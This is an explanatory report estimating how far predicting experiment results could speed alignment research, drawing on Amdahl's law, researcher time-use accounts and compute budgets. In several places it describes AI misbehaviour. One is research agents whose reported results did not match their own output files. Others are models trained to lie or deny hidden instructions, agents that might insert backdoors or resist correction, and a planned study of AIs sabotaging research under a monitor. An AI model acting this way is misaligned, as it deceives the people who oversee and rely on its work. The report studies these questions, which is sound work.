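# How far predicting experiment results could speed up alignment research

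## What limits the gain from predicting experiment results?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. In much of this work, researchers change how they train or instruct a model, measure what it then does, and use the result to choose the next experiment. Some researchers hope to shorten this loop with a predictor, a model that estimates an experiment's result, or the probability of a result, without running the experiment. The time a predictor could save depends on its accuracy and on the share of a project's time spent on experiments. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, converts that share into an upper limit on the speedup, which is often lower than one might expect.

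### One experiment from idea to write-up

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested whether honesty fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of honest answers, makes a language model less deceptive. The motivation was that if developers could make a model truthful to the best of its knowledge, they could question it about its own flaws before releasing it. The researchers hypothesized that honesty learned on unrelated subjects would carry over to the subjects the model lies about.

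Designing the experiment took more decisions than that summary suggests. The researchers defined a lie as a statement that the model itself believes to be false, so they needed evidence of what each model knew. They chose five test settings. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to intend harm. In another, researchers had trained a model to follow encrypted instructions and deny doing so. To score honesty in two of the settings, they kept only the questions that the original model answers correctly at least 75% of the time without pressure to lie. They counted the retrained model as honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure was less than 20 percentage points below the original model's accuracy without pressure. Three of the five models had been trained to lie, and any further training might undo that, so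 the researchers also fine-tuned on code, instruction-following data and ordinary web text as controls.

Next, in the coding stage, the researchers built the lying models, generated the training conversations (in one, a car-repair assistant admits that its instructions tell it to play down dangerous faults), and wrote the prompts that other Claude models used to judge the answers. In the running stage, they trained each variant, sampled its answers and scored them, repeating some methods at several strengths. The analysis showed that honesty fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and that adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. The best combination reached about 80% or more in three settings, but honesty fine-tuning reached only 36% in a setting about a model's hidden goal. Several more elaborate methods did worse than the simple ones. Finally, the researchers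 wrote up the results and released the training data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) later found that generic honesty fine-tuning also helps in models that were not built to lie for an experiment, though no technique it tested removed every false answer.

If a predictor had supplied the 52% at the start, the researchers would still have had to think of the question. They would also have had to do most of the design, because a prediction about "honesty" means little until someone has chosen the settings and the scoring rule. In the multiple-choice setting, for example, the starting honesty rate is 0% because the team kept only questions on which the model lies, and a predictor without that detail would get the baseline badly wrong. If the researchers trusted the predicted number, they could have skipped the coding and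 the runs, but not the write-up.

Predicting a result instead of running the experiment saves analysis time because there are no transcripts to read. But a predictor only returns a probability for a statement someone thought to enter, so it can miss unexpected findings. Wang and colleagues learned things from their runs that they had not set out to test. They tried to give a model a separate "honest-only" persona and found that honesty training aimed at that persona also made the model's ordinary persona more honest. A predictor also doesn't produce the retrained model, which is a loss when the project's purpose is to use that model for auditing.

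Some experiments give inconclusive results, and predicting such a result perfectly would leave a researcher about as unsure as running the experiment. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model's deception rate went from 21% to 18% after honesty-directed training, but the uncertainty interval on the change ran from a 19-point decrease to a 14-point increase.

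### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the predictor that motivates this question, the Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents, systems that plan and act to reach goals. The paper warns that capable agents may deceive people or resist correction. A Scientist AI would be non-agentic, with no goals of its own to pursue. It would form explanations of the data it has and return probabilities for statements. Under the proposal, human scientists could use it to speed up their research, developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems, and AI researchers could use it to work out how to build smarter systems safely. The main argument for this last use is trust, because an untrustworthy agent that helps design its own successors might insert code with back doors that its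 users cannot detect.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, has since described the central component, a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements, in more detail. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor outputs 0.05. For the honesty project, the statement might be that fine-tuning a named model on a named dataset raises its average honesty rate above 45%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. Its predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given some prior assumptions and a fixed body of data. The data separate established facts from mere claims, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions,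 such training has only a small chance of producing a predictor that does harm through hidden goals.

That proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to skip an experiment, because people usually run experiments when the existing data don't settle the question. More computing brings the predictor closer to what the data support, but it can't supply a fact that the data don't contain or imply.

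In the 2025 proposal, humans still run or simulate experiments, and the system uses predicted outcomes to help choose which ones. It holds several competing theories, samples the outcome each theory implies for a candidate experiment, and favours experiments whose outcomes would best distinguish between the theories. Using predictions to skip an experiment would be a further step, but a natural one, because an experiment can do little to show which theory is right if all the remaining theories imply nearly the same result. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists AI safety among the fields in which the organisation expects its system to accelerate research, but does not estimate by how much.

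### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with no steps done in parallel, and experiments take 50 of those hours. A tool that makes the experiments ten times faster cuts them to 5 hours and the whole project to 55, a speedup of about 1.82 times. Even if the experiments took no time, the other work would still take 50 hours, so the project would be only twice as fast.

The general case has the same steps. Let $T$ be the original duration, $p$ the fraction of it that the tool affects, and $k$ the factor by which that part gets faster. The unaffected part still takes $(1-p)T$, and the affected part now takes $pT/k$. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

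$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

As $k$ grows, the term $p/k$ shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches $1/(1-p)$. That value is the ceiling.

| Fraction affected, $p$ | Hours left out of 100 if that part is free | Speedup at $k=2$ | Speedup at $k=10$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

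At $p = 0.5$, going from a tenfold tool to an infinitely fast one adds less than 0.2 to the speedup. An error in $p$ can matter much more, especially when $p$ is high. Raising $p$ from 0.20 to 0.21 increases the ceiling on the speedup by less than 0.02, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 increases the ceiling by about 0.26, and at 0.9 the ceiling is 10. Someone who believes that experiments make up nearly all of alignment research therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of $p$.

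Amdahl (1967) made the original argument about computers that use many processors at once. About 40% of the instructions that programs executed at the time were for what he called data management housekeeping. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose design might halve the housekeeping, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. Halving it would leave 20% of the original work, which limits the speedup to 5 times. Cutting it to a third would leave about 13%, for a limit of 7.5 times. Amdahl himself put the limit at five to seven times. He concluded that effort to increase parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

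Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, which suits some research better than other research. In a note printed with the 2007 reissue of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential part can become negligible on larger problems. Similarly, if predictions took little effort, a research team might compare two hundred training methods instead of ten. The team would finish no sooner but might well do better research, which the formula doesn't capture because it only measures how much sooner the same project ends. The formula also assumes that the parts of a project can't substitute for one another, whereas the economic models of automated research allow substitution.

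### Which share goes into the formula

For a computer program, $p$ is clearly defined as a fraction of running time. But "the share of alignment research that is experimentation" could mean a share of researchers' working hours, of elapsed time, or of computing, and these three shares can be very different for the same project.

A researcher might launch a training run at six in the evening and read the results at eight the next morning. The run takes perhaps ten minutes of labour and fourteen hours of elapsed time, and it may use most of the project's computing. If the researcher would have gone home at six anyway, an instant result would have saved almost no working time. If they had launched the same run at nine in the morning, with nothing else to do until it ended, they would have lost a full working day.

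The formula applies directly only to elapsed time on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when the project finishes. Suppose experiments run for 60 hours of a 100-hour project, but for 40 of those hours the researcher is busy writing code that the project needs anyway. Making the experiments instant saves only 20 hours, so $p$ is 0.2 and the maximum speedup is 1.25 times. Using 0.6 would wrongly give 2.5. Measuring working hours instead can make $p$ too low, because a week spent waiting for processors may not be counted. Computing costs money, but it enters the formula only where a shortage makes people wait.

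This gives a first candidate for $p$, the *run share*, which is the fraction of a project's elapsed time in which running or queued experiments hold up the work. It is the right quantity for faster processors or a shorter queue. A predictor can also save coding and debugging time, because researchers can consult it before writing any code and skip the experiment if they accept the answer. The second candidate is therefore the *build-and-run share*, the fraction of elapsed time spent coding, debugging and running experiments.

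The hours below are invented, to show how far apart the two can be. Measured time shares vary a good deal between projects.

| Stage | Hours on the critical path | With instant runs | With a trusted prediction before coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and reading | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Design | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coding and debugging | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Waiting for runs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis | 10 | 10 | 10 |
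| Writing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The run share here is 0.2 and the build-and-run share is 0.6, so counting build time as well as run time doubles the ceiling. The last column assumes that predictions could replace every planned experiment, which is generous. Coverage, the fraction of planned experimental work that a prediction could replace, will be lower in practice, and someone still has to write any code that the team needs for another purpose. Predictions would also remove some of the analysis. If they removed half of it, the total would drop to 35 hours and the speedup would rise to almost 2.9.

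Interviews with AI researchers suggest that the run share is smaller than the build-and-run share, at least for small experiments. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and concluded that forming hypotheses and planning take relatively little of a project's time, while coding and debugging take a lot. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They said that most of the effort in small experiments tends to go into writing the code. But most of the five saw the running time of experiments as the main obstacle to much faster progress, and one described a backlog of jobs already waiting for processors. These are small samples, and the Forethought interviews were about making AI more capable, where experiments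 may be larger than in much alignment work. Still, they suggest that some projects have a small run share and a large build-and-run share, while in others the two are close.

The interviews also predate much of the current use of AI for coding. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes engineers and researchers handing over more and more of their work to AI systems. If such help cut the 40 hours of coding in the invented project to 10, the project would take 70 hours without a predictor. Instant runs would cut that to 50 hours, a speedup of 1.4, and a trusted prediction before coding would cut it to 40, a speedup of 1.75. Faster coding raises the first ceiling because runs take up a larger share of the project, and lowers the second because a predictor has less coding time to save.

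## How much of alignment researchers' time goes to experiments?

No published survey appears to measure how alignment researchers divide their time between the stages of a project. The closest is a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how they split their working time between activities. The write-up doesn't analyse the answers to this question, and its categories of worker don't separate alignment from other fields. The answers also may not be very reliable. When METR screened the responses for poor quality, the most common fault by far was an impossible time allocation, such as one in which the minimum shares added up to 150% or more.

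*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) suggested measuring researchers' time use with screen recordings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommended that AI companies start tracking how their researchers spend their time, and that outside organisations build the software for it. For now, estimates of the time spent on experiments have to come from interviews, a few first-person accounts and the logs of AI systems that do research themselves.

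### Before coding agents

In his 2024 interviews for the research group Epoch AI, Owen also asked the eight researchers what would change if an AI system could carry out a well-defined experiment by itself. His example was replacing one component of a language model with a variant that needs less compute, training the model a little further and measuring its performance. One participant, who had spent at least a month on experiments like this, thought such a system would automate 60% of their working time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. Five of the eight broadly agreed with the higher estimate and three with the lower.

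The 60% is closer to the share of time spent building and running experiments than to the share spent running them alone, because the imagined system would also write the code. If that figure held for a project's elapsed time, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 2.5 times. The sceptic's estimate, read as three days out of sixty, is 5%, which would cap the speedup at about 1.05 times. The sceptic also argued that writing the code yourself is part of good research on a new problem, because you see every decision you have to make and can revisit those decisions when something breaks. A team that accepts a prediction instead of building the experiment would also lose that benefit.

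Most people in this sample built or improved models. Three worked at large AI companies, two on open-source projects and one at a start-up, and two were graduate students. The speciality nearest to alignment was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to Owen, participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Those directly involved in large-scale training described it as a significant challenge, and one of them kept a detailed spreadsheet of training jobs. Senior participants coded less because they spent more time managing others. An average over these eight people would therefore be a poor estimate for alignment research, where both the size of experiments and the mix of roles may differ.

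In a 2022 survey of 22 alignment researchers about their workflows, the accounts of empirical work were similar, but those of theoretical work were very different. Respondents who did programming or interpretability said that coding and debugging took by far the most time, and one estimated 70–75%. A researcher who ran reinforcement learning experiments spent about 50% of the time programming them, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas, but said the split probably varied wildly from week to week. Conceptual researchers listed reading, writing, discussion and mathematical proofs. One respondent spent 60% of the time thinking alone, and another spent 45% writing and editing blog posts, much of it to work out what they thought.

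Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had moved from mathematical theory towards experiments, gave a similar figure in an interview from around the same time. On an empirical day he spent about six hours coding, one reading and one or two in conversation, so coding took between two thirds and three quarters of the day. His theory days were a fairly even mixture of reading, writing and thinking. A researcher who alternates between the two kinds of day spends a much smaller share of the month building and running experiments than of an empirical day.

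Ethan Perez, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described how long his projects took. Brainstorming took about a month, implementation one to six months, and the final experiments and the paper about another month, so implementation was between a third and three quarters of the project. If a predictor could remove that whole phase, projects would go at most 1.5 to 4 times faster. That is probably too high, because during implementation Perez also met his adviser every week and decided what to try next, which a predictor wouldn't do for him. However, some of the last month also went to experiments.

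### Machine time and waiting

None of these figures separates coding from waiting for runs, which is necessary for estimating the run share. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, gives good reasons not to estimate waiting from machine time, even though machine time is easy to log. His advice is for highly experimental work on language models, such as testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and he excludes interpretability. He says that strong researchers in this area are rarely held up by computing or by the running time of experiments, especially early in a project. They design small experiments, and if one takes a while they run others in parallel or write the code for the next.

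Perez recommends keeping an experiment running almost around the clock, and limiting frequent experiments to under about 16 hours so they finish overnight. The researcher reads the results in the morning, decides what to run next, implements it during the day and starts it before going home. To keep runs this short, he suggests using a smaller model or testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. He also suggests trying an idea in a chat window before training anything, and leaving reinforcement learning until last because it is slow and needs complicated code.

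A 14-hour run each night keeps the processors busy for 70 hours in a five-day week, but takes up almost none of a researcher's working time if they spend each day writing the next experiment.

Perez is describing his best collaborators, so other researchers probably spend more time waiting for experiments. He also makes an exception for experiments that take longer than about 18 hours and can't be shortened. Even so, hours of machine time overstate the share of researchers' time that goes to running experiments in this kind of work, perhaps by a lot.

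Running experiments overnight works well because implementing the next experiment takes most of a day. If it took one hour, the researcher could have the follow-up ready by ten in the morning, and a 14-hour run would end at midnight. Each line of work would still produce one result per day, but the length of the run would now be the limit. Faster coding can therefore leave researchers waiting for runs that previously did not delay them.

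### Coding agents and the run share

By 2026 many researchers were giving much of their coding to agents, AI systems that write, run and debug code with limited supervision. In the survey by METR, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI tools. The median reported gain in the value of the work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected such a gap, because people take on extra, less important tasks when AI makes them quick. Even the smaller figure may be too high, since participants in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who presumably know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey.

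METR (2026) used transcripts instead of opinions, analyzing 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff had with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but only for tasks the staff had chosen to do with the agent. A tenfold speedup of all coding is therefore near the optimistic end, and a threefold speedup may be more typical.

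Suppose a 100-hour project consists of 50 hours of coding, 20 hours of waiting for runs and 30 hours of thinking and writing. Waiting is 20% of the total, so instant runs could make the project at most 1.25 times as fast. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 5 hours and the project takes 55. Waiting is then 36% of the total, and instant runs could make the project at most 55/35, or about 1.57, times as fast.

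| Speedup of coding | Total hours | Run share | Ceiling with instant runs | Build-and-run share | Ceiling with no coding or runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 1.25 | 70% | 3.33 |
| 1.5 times | 83 | 24% | 1.32 | 64% | 2.78 |
| 3 times | 67 | 30% | 1.43 | 55% | 2.22 |
| 10 times | 55 | 36% | 1.57 | 45% | 1.83 |
| Coding takes no time | 50 | 40% | 1.67 | 40% | 1.67 |

As in the previous section's example, faster coding raises the first ceiling and lowers the second. The two shares converge as coding time approaches zero, so it matters less which one goes into the formula.

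In this example, no experiments run while the researcher is coding. Suppose that the original project also had 30 hours of runs during coding. When coding shrinks to 5 hours, only 5 hours of those runs can overlap with it, and the researcher spends the other 25 waiting unless they find something else to do. The project then takes 80 hours, including 45 of waiting. The run share is 56% and the ceiling is about 2.3, considerably higher than the simple calculation gives.

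Researchers may also use the time they save to run more experiments. If the team in the table did twice as many experiments with the tenfold coding speedup, it would spend 10 hours coding and 40 waiting, and the run share would be 50%. This may be happening at OpenAI, where experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), although its computing had also grown a lot since 2025. By then, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

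OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a task list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) to see what the agents were doing. The list is named after O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The "run" category includes watching training runs for faults and keeping the hardware working. It covers work that people or agents do, so it doesn't measure how long anyone waits, and Epoch AI doesn't say how many hours any of the tasks take.

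In January 2026 most of the agents' output at OpenAI was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the output. An agent that monitors a training run saves labour but doesn't shorten the run, so waiting takes up a larger fraction of the remaining time. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort. The output figures count text that agents produced and can't be converted into shares of a project's time.

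People also still spend time on code that agents write. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) provides one of the few time logs, for a project to generate and test multiple-choice questions. The project took about 80 hours of researcher time over ten days. Agents generated the content, but building and operating the software pipeline still took 42 of those hours (52.5%). Defining the problem took 8 hours. This is a single project outside alignment, but it is a reason to doubt that coding agents have already made the build stage negligible.

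### When agents do the whole project

Logs from autonomous AI research agents give a rough upper end for the share of research time spent running experiments. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) gave each agent eight processors and 16 or 24 hours to improve a small language model. The agents could change the training data, the training method and, on some tasks, the software through which the model acts. Training and scoring took 76–91% of elapsed time on a mathematics task and 63–88% on a software engineering task. Across all runs with usable records, the range was 35–95%. The run at 35% has no activity records for another 36% of its time, so its true figure may be higher.

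Few human projects will come close to a run share of 76–91%, which would mean a ceiling between about 4 and 11. The agents had no paper to write and no colleagues to consult. Their instructions were to keep processes in the foreground, which makes it harder to do other work during a run. They also had a fixed time budget, so an agent that finished its code early could fill the remaining hours with more training. And their goal was to produce a better model, so they had to do at least the final training run, even if a predictor could have guessed its score accurately.

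In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents produce 117 computer science papers, from idea to manuscript. All three agents spent most of their time on the experiment stage, which includes coding. Kimi Code was the fastest, taking about 4 hours compared with 13 for Claude Code, but in 77% of its papers the reported results did not match its own output files. A low share of time on experiments can mean that the researcher skipped them.

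For evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, the slowest steps may involve other people. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, sketched a future project on whether AI models can cooperate to sabotage research while another system monitors them. In this sketch, agents do nearly all of the coding in about 8 hours, but the project takes about 42 days. Fine-tuning some public models and getting access to a company's unreleased model each take 10 days, and the two waits appear to overlap. The final evaluations take 2 days, and review takes 22 days, including 14 at the company whose model the researchers tested.

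If every run in this project were instant, the researchers would still have to wait for access to the model, so they would finish only about 2 days sooner, a speedup of 1.05. If they also trusted a prediction for the unreleased model, they would not need access to it and could save about 12 days, a speedup of 1.4. Kwa's timeline is hypothetical, and he expects people would adapt to such delays by running several projects at once. That would get more research done without making any one project faster.

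Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher who took part in the exercise behind Kwa's sketch, proposed something close to a predictor for this situation. Each draft report would come with an agent's best guesses at the benchmark results and at particular colleagues' comments. The researcher would use these guesses to revise the draft before sending it out. If the guessed comments were accurate, they might save a round or two of review, which is time that the build-and-run share doesn't include. The company's 14-day review would probably stay, since its purpose is to get the company's actual response.

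### Estimates by type of work

The shares in the table at the end of this section are informed guesses for projects in late 2026 in which people use coding agents. Some projects will fall outside the ranges.

In 2022, conceptual researchers spent their time mainly on reading, writing, discussion and proofs, so the estimates for theory include some coding and an occasional numerical check.

For interpretability, a plausible split of researchers' time before coding agents is 65% coding, 10% waiting and 25% everything else. The coding share is a little below the 70–75% that one respondent reported in 2022. The waiting share is low because many interpretability experiments examine an existing model and so need little training. If coding becomes three to ten times faster, the run share becomes 18–24% and the build-and-run share 40–56%. In the table, both ranges are slightly wider because the starting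 split is a guess.

The estimates for evaluations start from Kwa's project, where runs alone delayed the work about 5% of the time, and runs and access to the model together delayed it about 29% of the time. Some evaluations are much simpler because they involve no outside review or unreleased model. In those, the share of time spent building and running experiments could reach half.

Post-training is any training done after a model has first learned from a large body of text, such as the honesty fine-tuning in the previous section's example. It has the highest run share of the four because each new idea usually needs a new training run. The estimate is lower than most of the figures Peng and colleagues recorded because people also have to think, write and talk to each other, and can do some of this while a model trains.

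Each ceiling assumes that predictions, or instant runs, cover every experiment in the project.

| Type of work | Run share (estimate) | Ceiling with instant runs | Build-and-run share (estimate) | Ceiling with no coding or runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0–5% | 1.00–1.05 | 0–15% | 1.00–1.18 |
| Interpretability | 10–25% | 1.11–1.33 | 40–60% | 1.67–2.50 |
| Evaluations | 5–30% | 1.05–1.43 | 20–50% | 1.25–2.00 |
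| Post-training | 30–60% | 1.43–2.50 | 50–75% | 2.00–4.00 |

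## How much do computing and waiting hold up alignment experiments?

The estimates above are for researchers who can get the processors they need. When processors are scarce, researchers may wait longer for results or give up on some experiments.

Suppose a fine-tuning run takes 20 hours on eight processors. If eight are free, the researcher gets the result in 20 hours. If other people's jobs occupy them for the next 30 hours, the result takes 50 hours. If the experiment instead needs 800 processors and the team can't pay for them, the researcher drops the idea without waiting at all.

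Long runs and queues can increase the run share, but experiments that nobody runs have no effect on it. A team that lacks the compute for its best experiments may therefore have a low run share even though compute severely limits its research. A good predictor might help such a team a lot by answering questions it would otherwise have left open, a gain that Amdahl's law doesn't include.

### Spending on compute and time spent waiting

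A budget is a poor guide to the run share. A researcher who is paid $150 an hour and works eight hours a day costs $1,200 a day. Suppose the researcher starts a 14-hour run on 64 processors every evening. At $2 per processor-hour, each run costs about $1,790, or 60% of the day's spending, but the researcher spends no working time waiting for it. If the researcher instead spent seven hours of the working day waiting for a run on one processor, the compute would cost $14, about 1% of the day's spending.

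In July 2026, METR published results for AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Experiments, rather than the agents' own work, made up around 70–90% of the dollar cost of most attempts, although one training run takes less than two minutes. The agents had constant access to four machines with H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, and ran many experiments, probably inefficiently. The share of their time they spent waiting may have been much smaller than 70–90%.

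Spending a larger share of the budget on compute can reduce the time researchers spend waiting, for example when a team rents twice as many processors to clear its queue.

The same caution applies to the budgets of whole companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 ($3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research), and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Press reports gave the research cost as $1 billion after spreading it over several years, which Epoch AI assumed meant $2 billion in total. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

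Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models that OpenAI released. For example, it assumed that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released, as well as failed jobs, debugging and processors that sat idle between runs.

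OpenAI's remaining 90.4% is a share of spending rather than time, so it would be a mistake to put it into Amdahl's law, which would give a maximum speedup of more than 10 times. Some of that money bought training data that the company would still need even if it could predict every experiment. The estimate also doesn't separate alignment from the much larger effort to make models more capable.

### Compute for safety teams

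OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment when it publicly committed 20% of its computing resources to the problem. The promise was to its Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received that amount, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz's summary of the same reporting added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. One person said the company never made clear whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

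daily.dev's summary *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* says that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1–2%. That figure is second-hand and the earlier accounts rely on unnamed sources, but all of them put the share far below 20%. Refused requests suggest that the team had to postpone, shrink or abandon some experiments, though how much time it lost is unknown.

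The most recent figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covered how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

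News accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes says it is the share of compute that went to research driven by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says 6–12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The 6% is therefore safer to use, but "safety work" may include watching models for misuse, so the share for alignment experiments could be smaller.

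Six percent can still be a lot of compute. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the July share held for those six months, safety work received about $356 million, nearly the same as the $357 million or so that MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all their research and development compute in a year. Budgets have also grown since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

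But a large budget doesn't guarantee short queues, because safety teams compete with customers and capability researchers for processors. Anthropic said in its filing that customers consistently want more compute than it has, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it divides the supply.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models where extra safety compute should come from. In the main version of the model, taking compute from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This result depends on how much safety knowledge the extra compute adds, which nobody has measured well. If safety researchers mostly lack ideas or time to write code, more processors will help them less than the model implies.

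Comparable current figures don't appear to be public for safety teams at the other leading AI companies, or for the universities and nonprofits that do alignment research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they split their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let outside auditors check the numbers. One of their categories is research and development with minimal effects on capabilities. In their made-up example, that category gets 4% of compute, capabilities research gets 64%, and 7% is idle.

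Even with such disclosures, the published share could understate alignment work, because any project that also improves capabilities would count as capabilities research. The proposed logs would record when each job ran but not when the researcher requested it, so they wouldn't show how long researchers had waited.

### A forecast of where compute is the limit

Without data on queues, we can instead ask which kinds of research would speed up if more people or AI agents worked on them. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, rated ten research areas on this, from 1 (compute is the main limit) to 10 (labour is the main limit).

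| Research area | Score |
|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10.0 |
| AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) | 8.1 |
| Interpretability | 7.9 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 7.6 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 6.8 |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | 6.6 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 5.3 |
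| Post-training | 4.4 |
| Data generation | 3.9 |
| Improvements to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training | 2.1 |

The five safety areas average 8.1, compared with 4.5 for the five capabilities areas. If this is right, compute limits alignment research less than it limits work on more capable models, and estimates of compute bottlenecks based on AI companies' main research will be too high for alignment.

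The evidence behind the scores is thin. The forecaster skimmed some papers, read AI-written reports about daily work in each area, and scored each area from 1 to 10. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also gave ratings, and the final score weighted the forecaster's rating to theirs five to three. The forecast took about a week and included one pilot interview, and the forecaster asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The decimals come from averaging, and a difference as small as 7.9 versus 7.6 probably means nothing.

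The scores also can't be converted into shares of time, so interpretability's 7.9 doesn't mean that its researchers spend 21% of their time waiting for compute. The ranking agrees with the run shares estimated in the previous section, where theory was lowest and post-training highest. But the forecast includes post-training under capabilities research, so it has no separate score for projects such as honesty fine-tuning.

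### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study by members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives enough detail to estimate a run share for this kind of post-training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that invent and test training methods. They gave the agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model). For each failure, they chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

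Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each of the five read the survey and the results so far, picked a method, and described it in a short paper with no results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer version of the H100. It then sent the trained model to a separate evaluator and shared the score with the other agents before proposing its next method.

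The score on each test is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to a perfect 1. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

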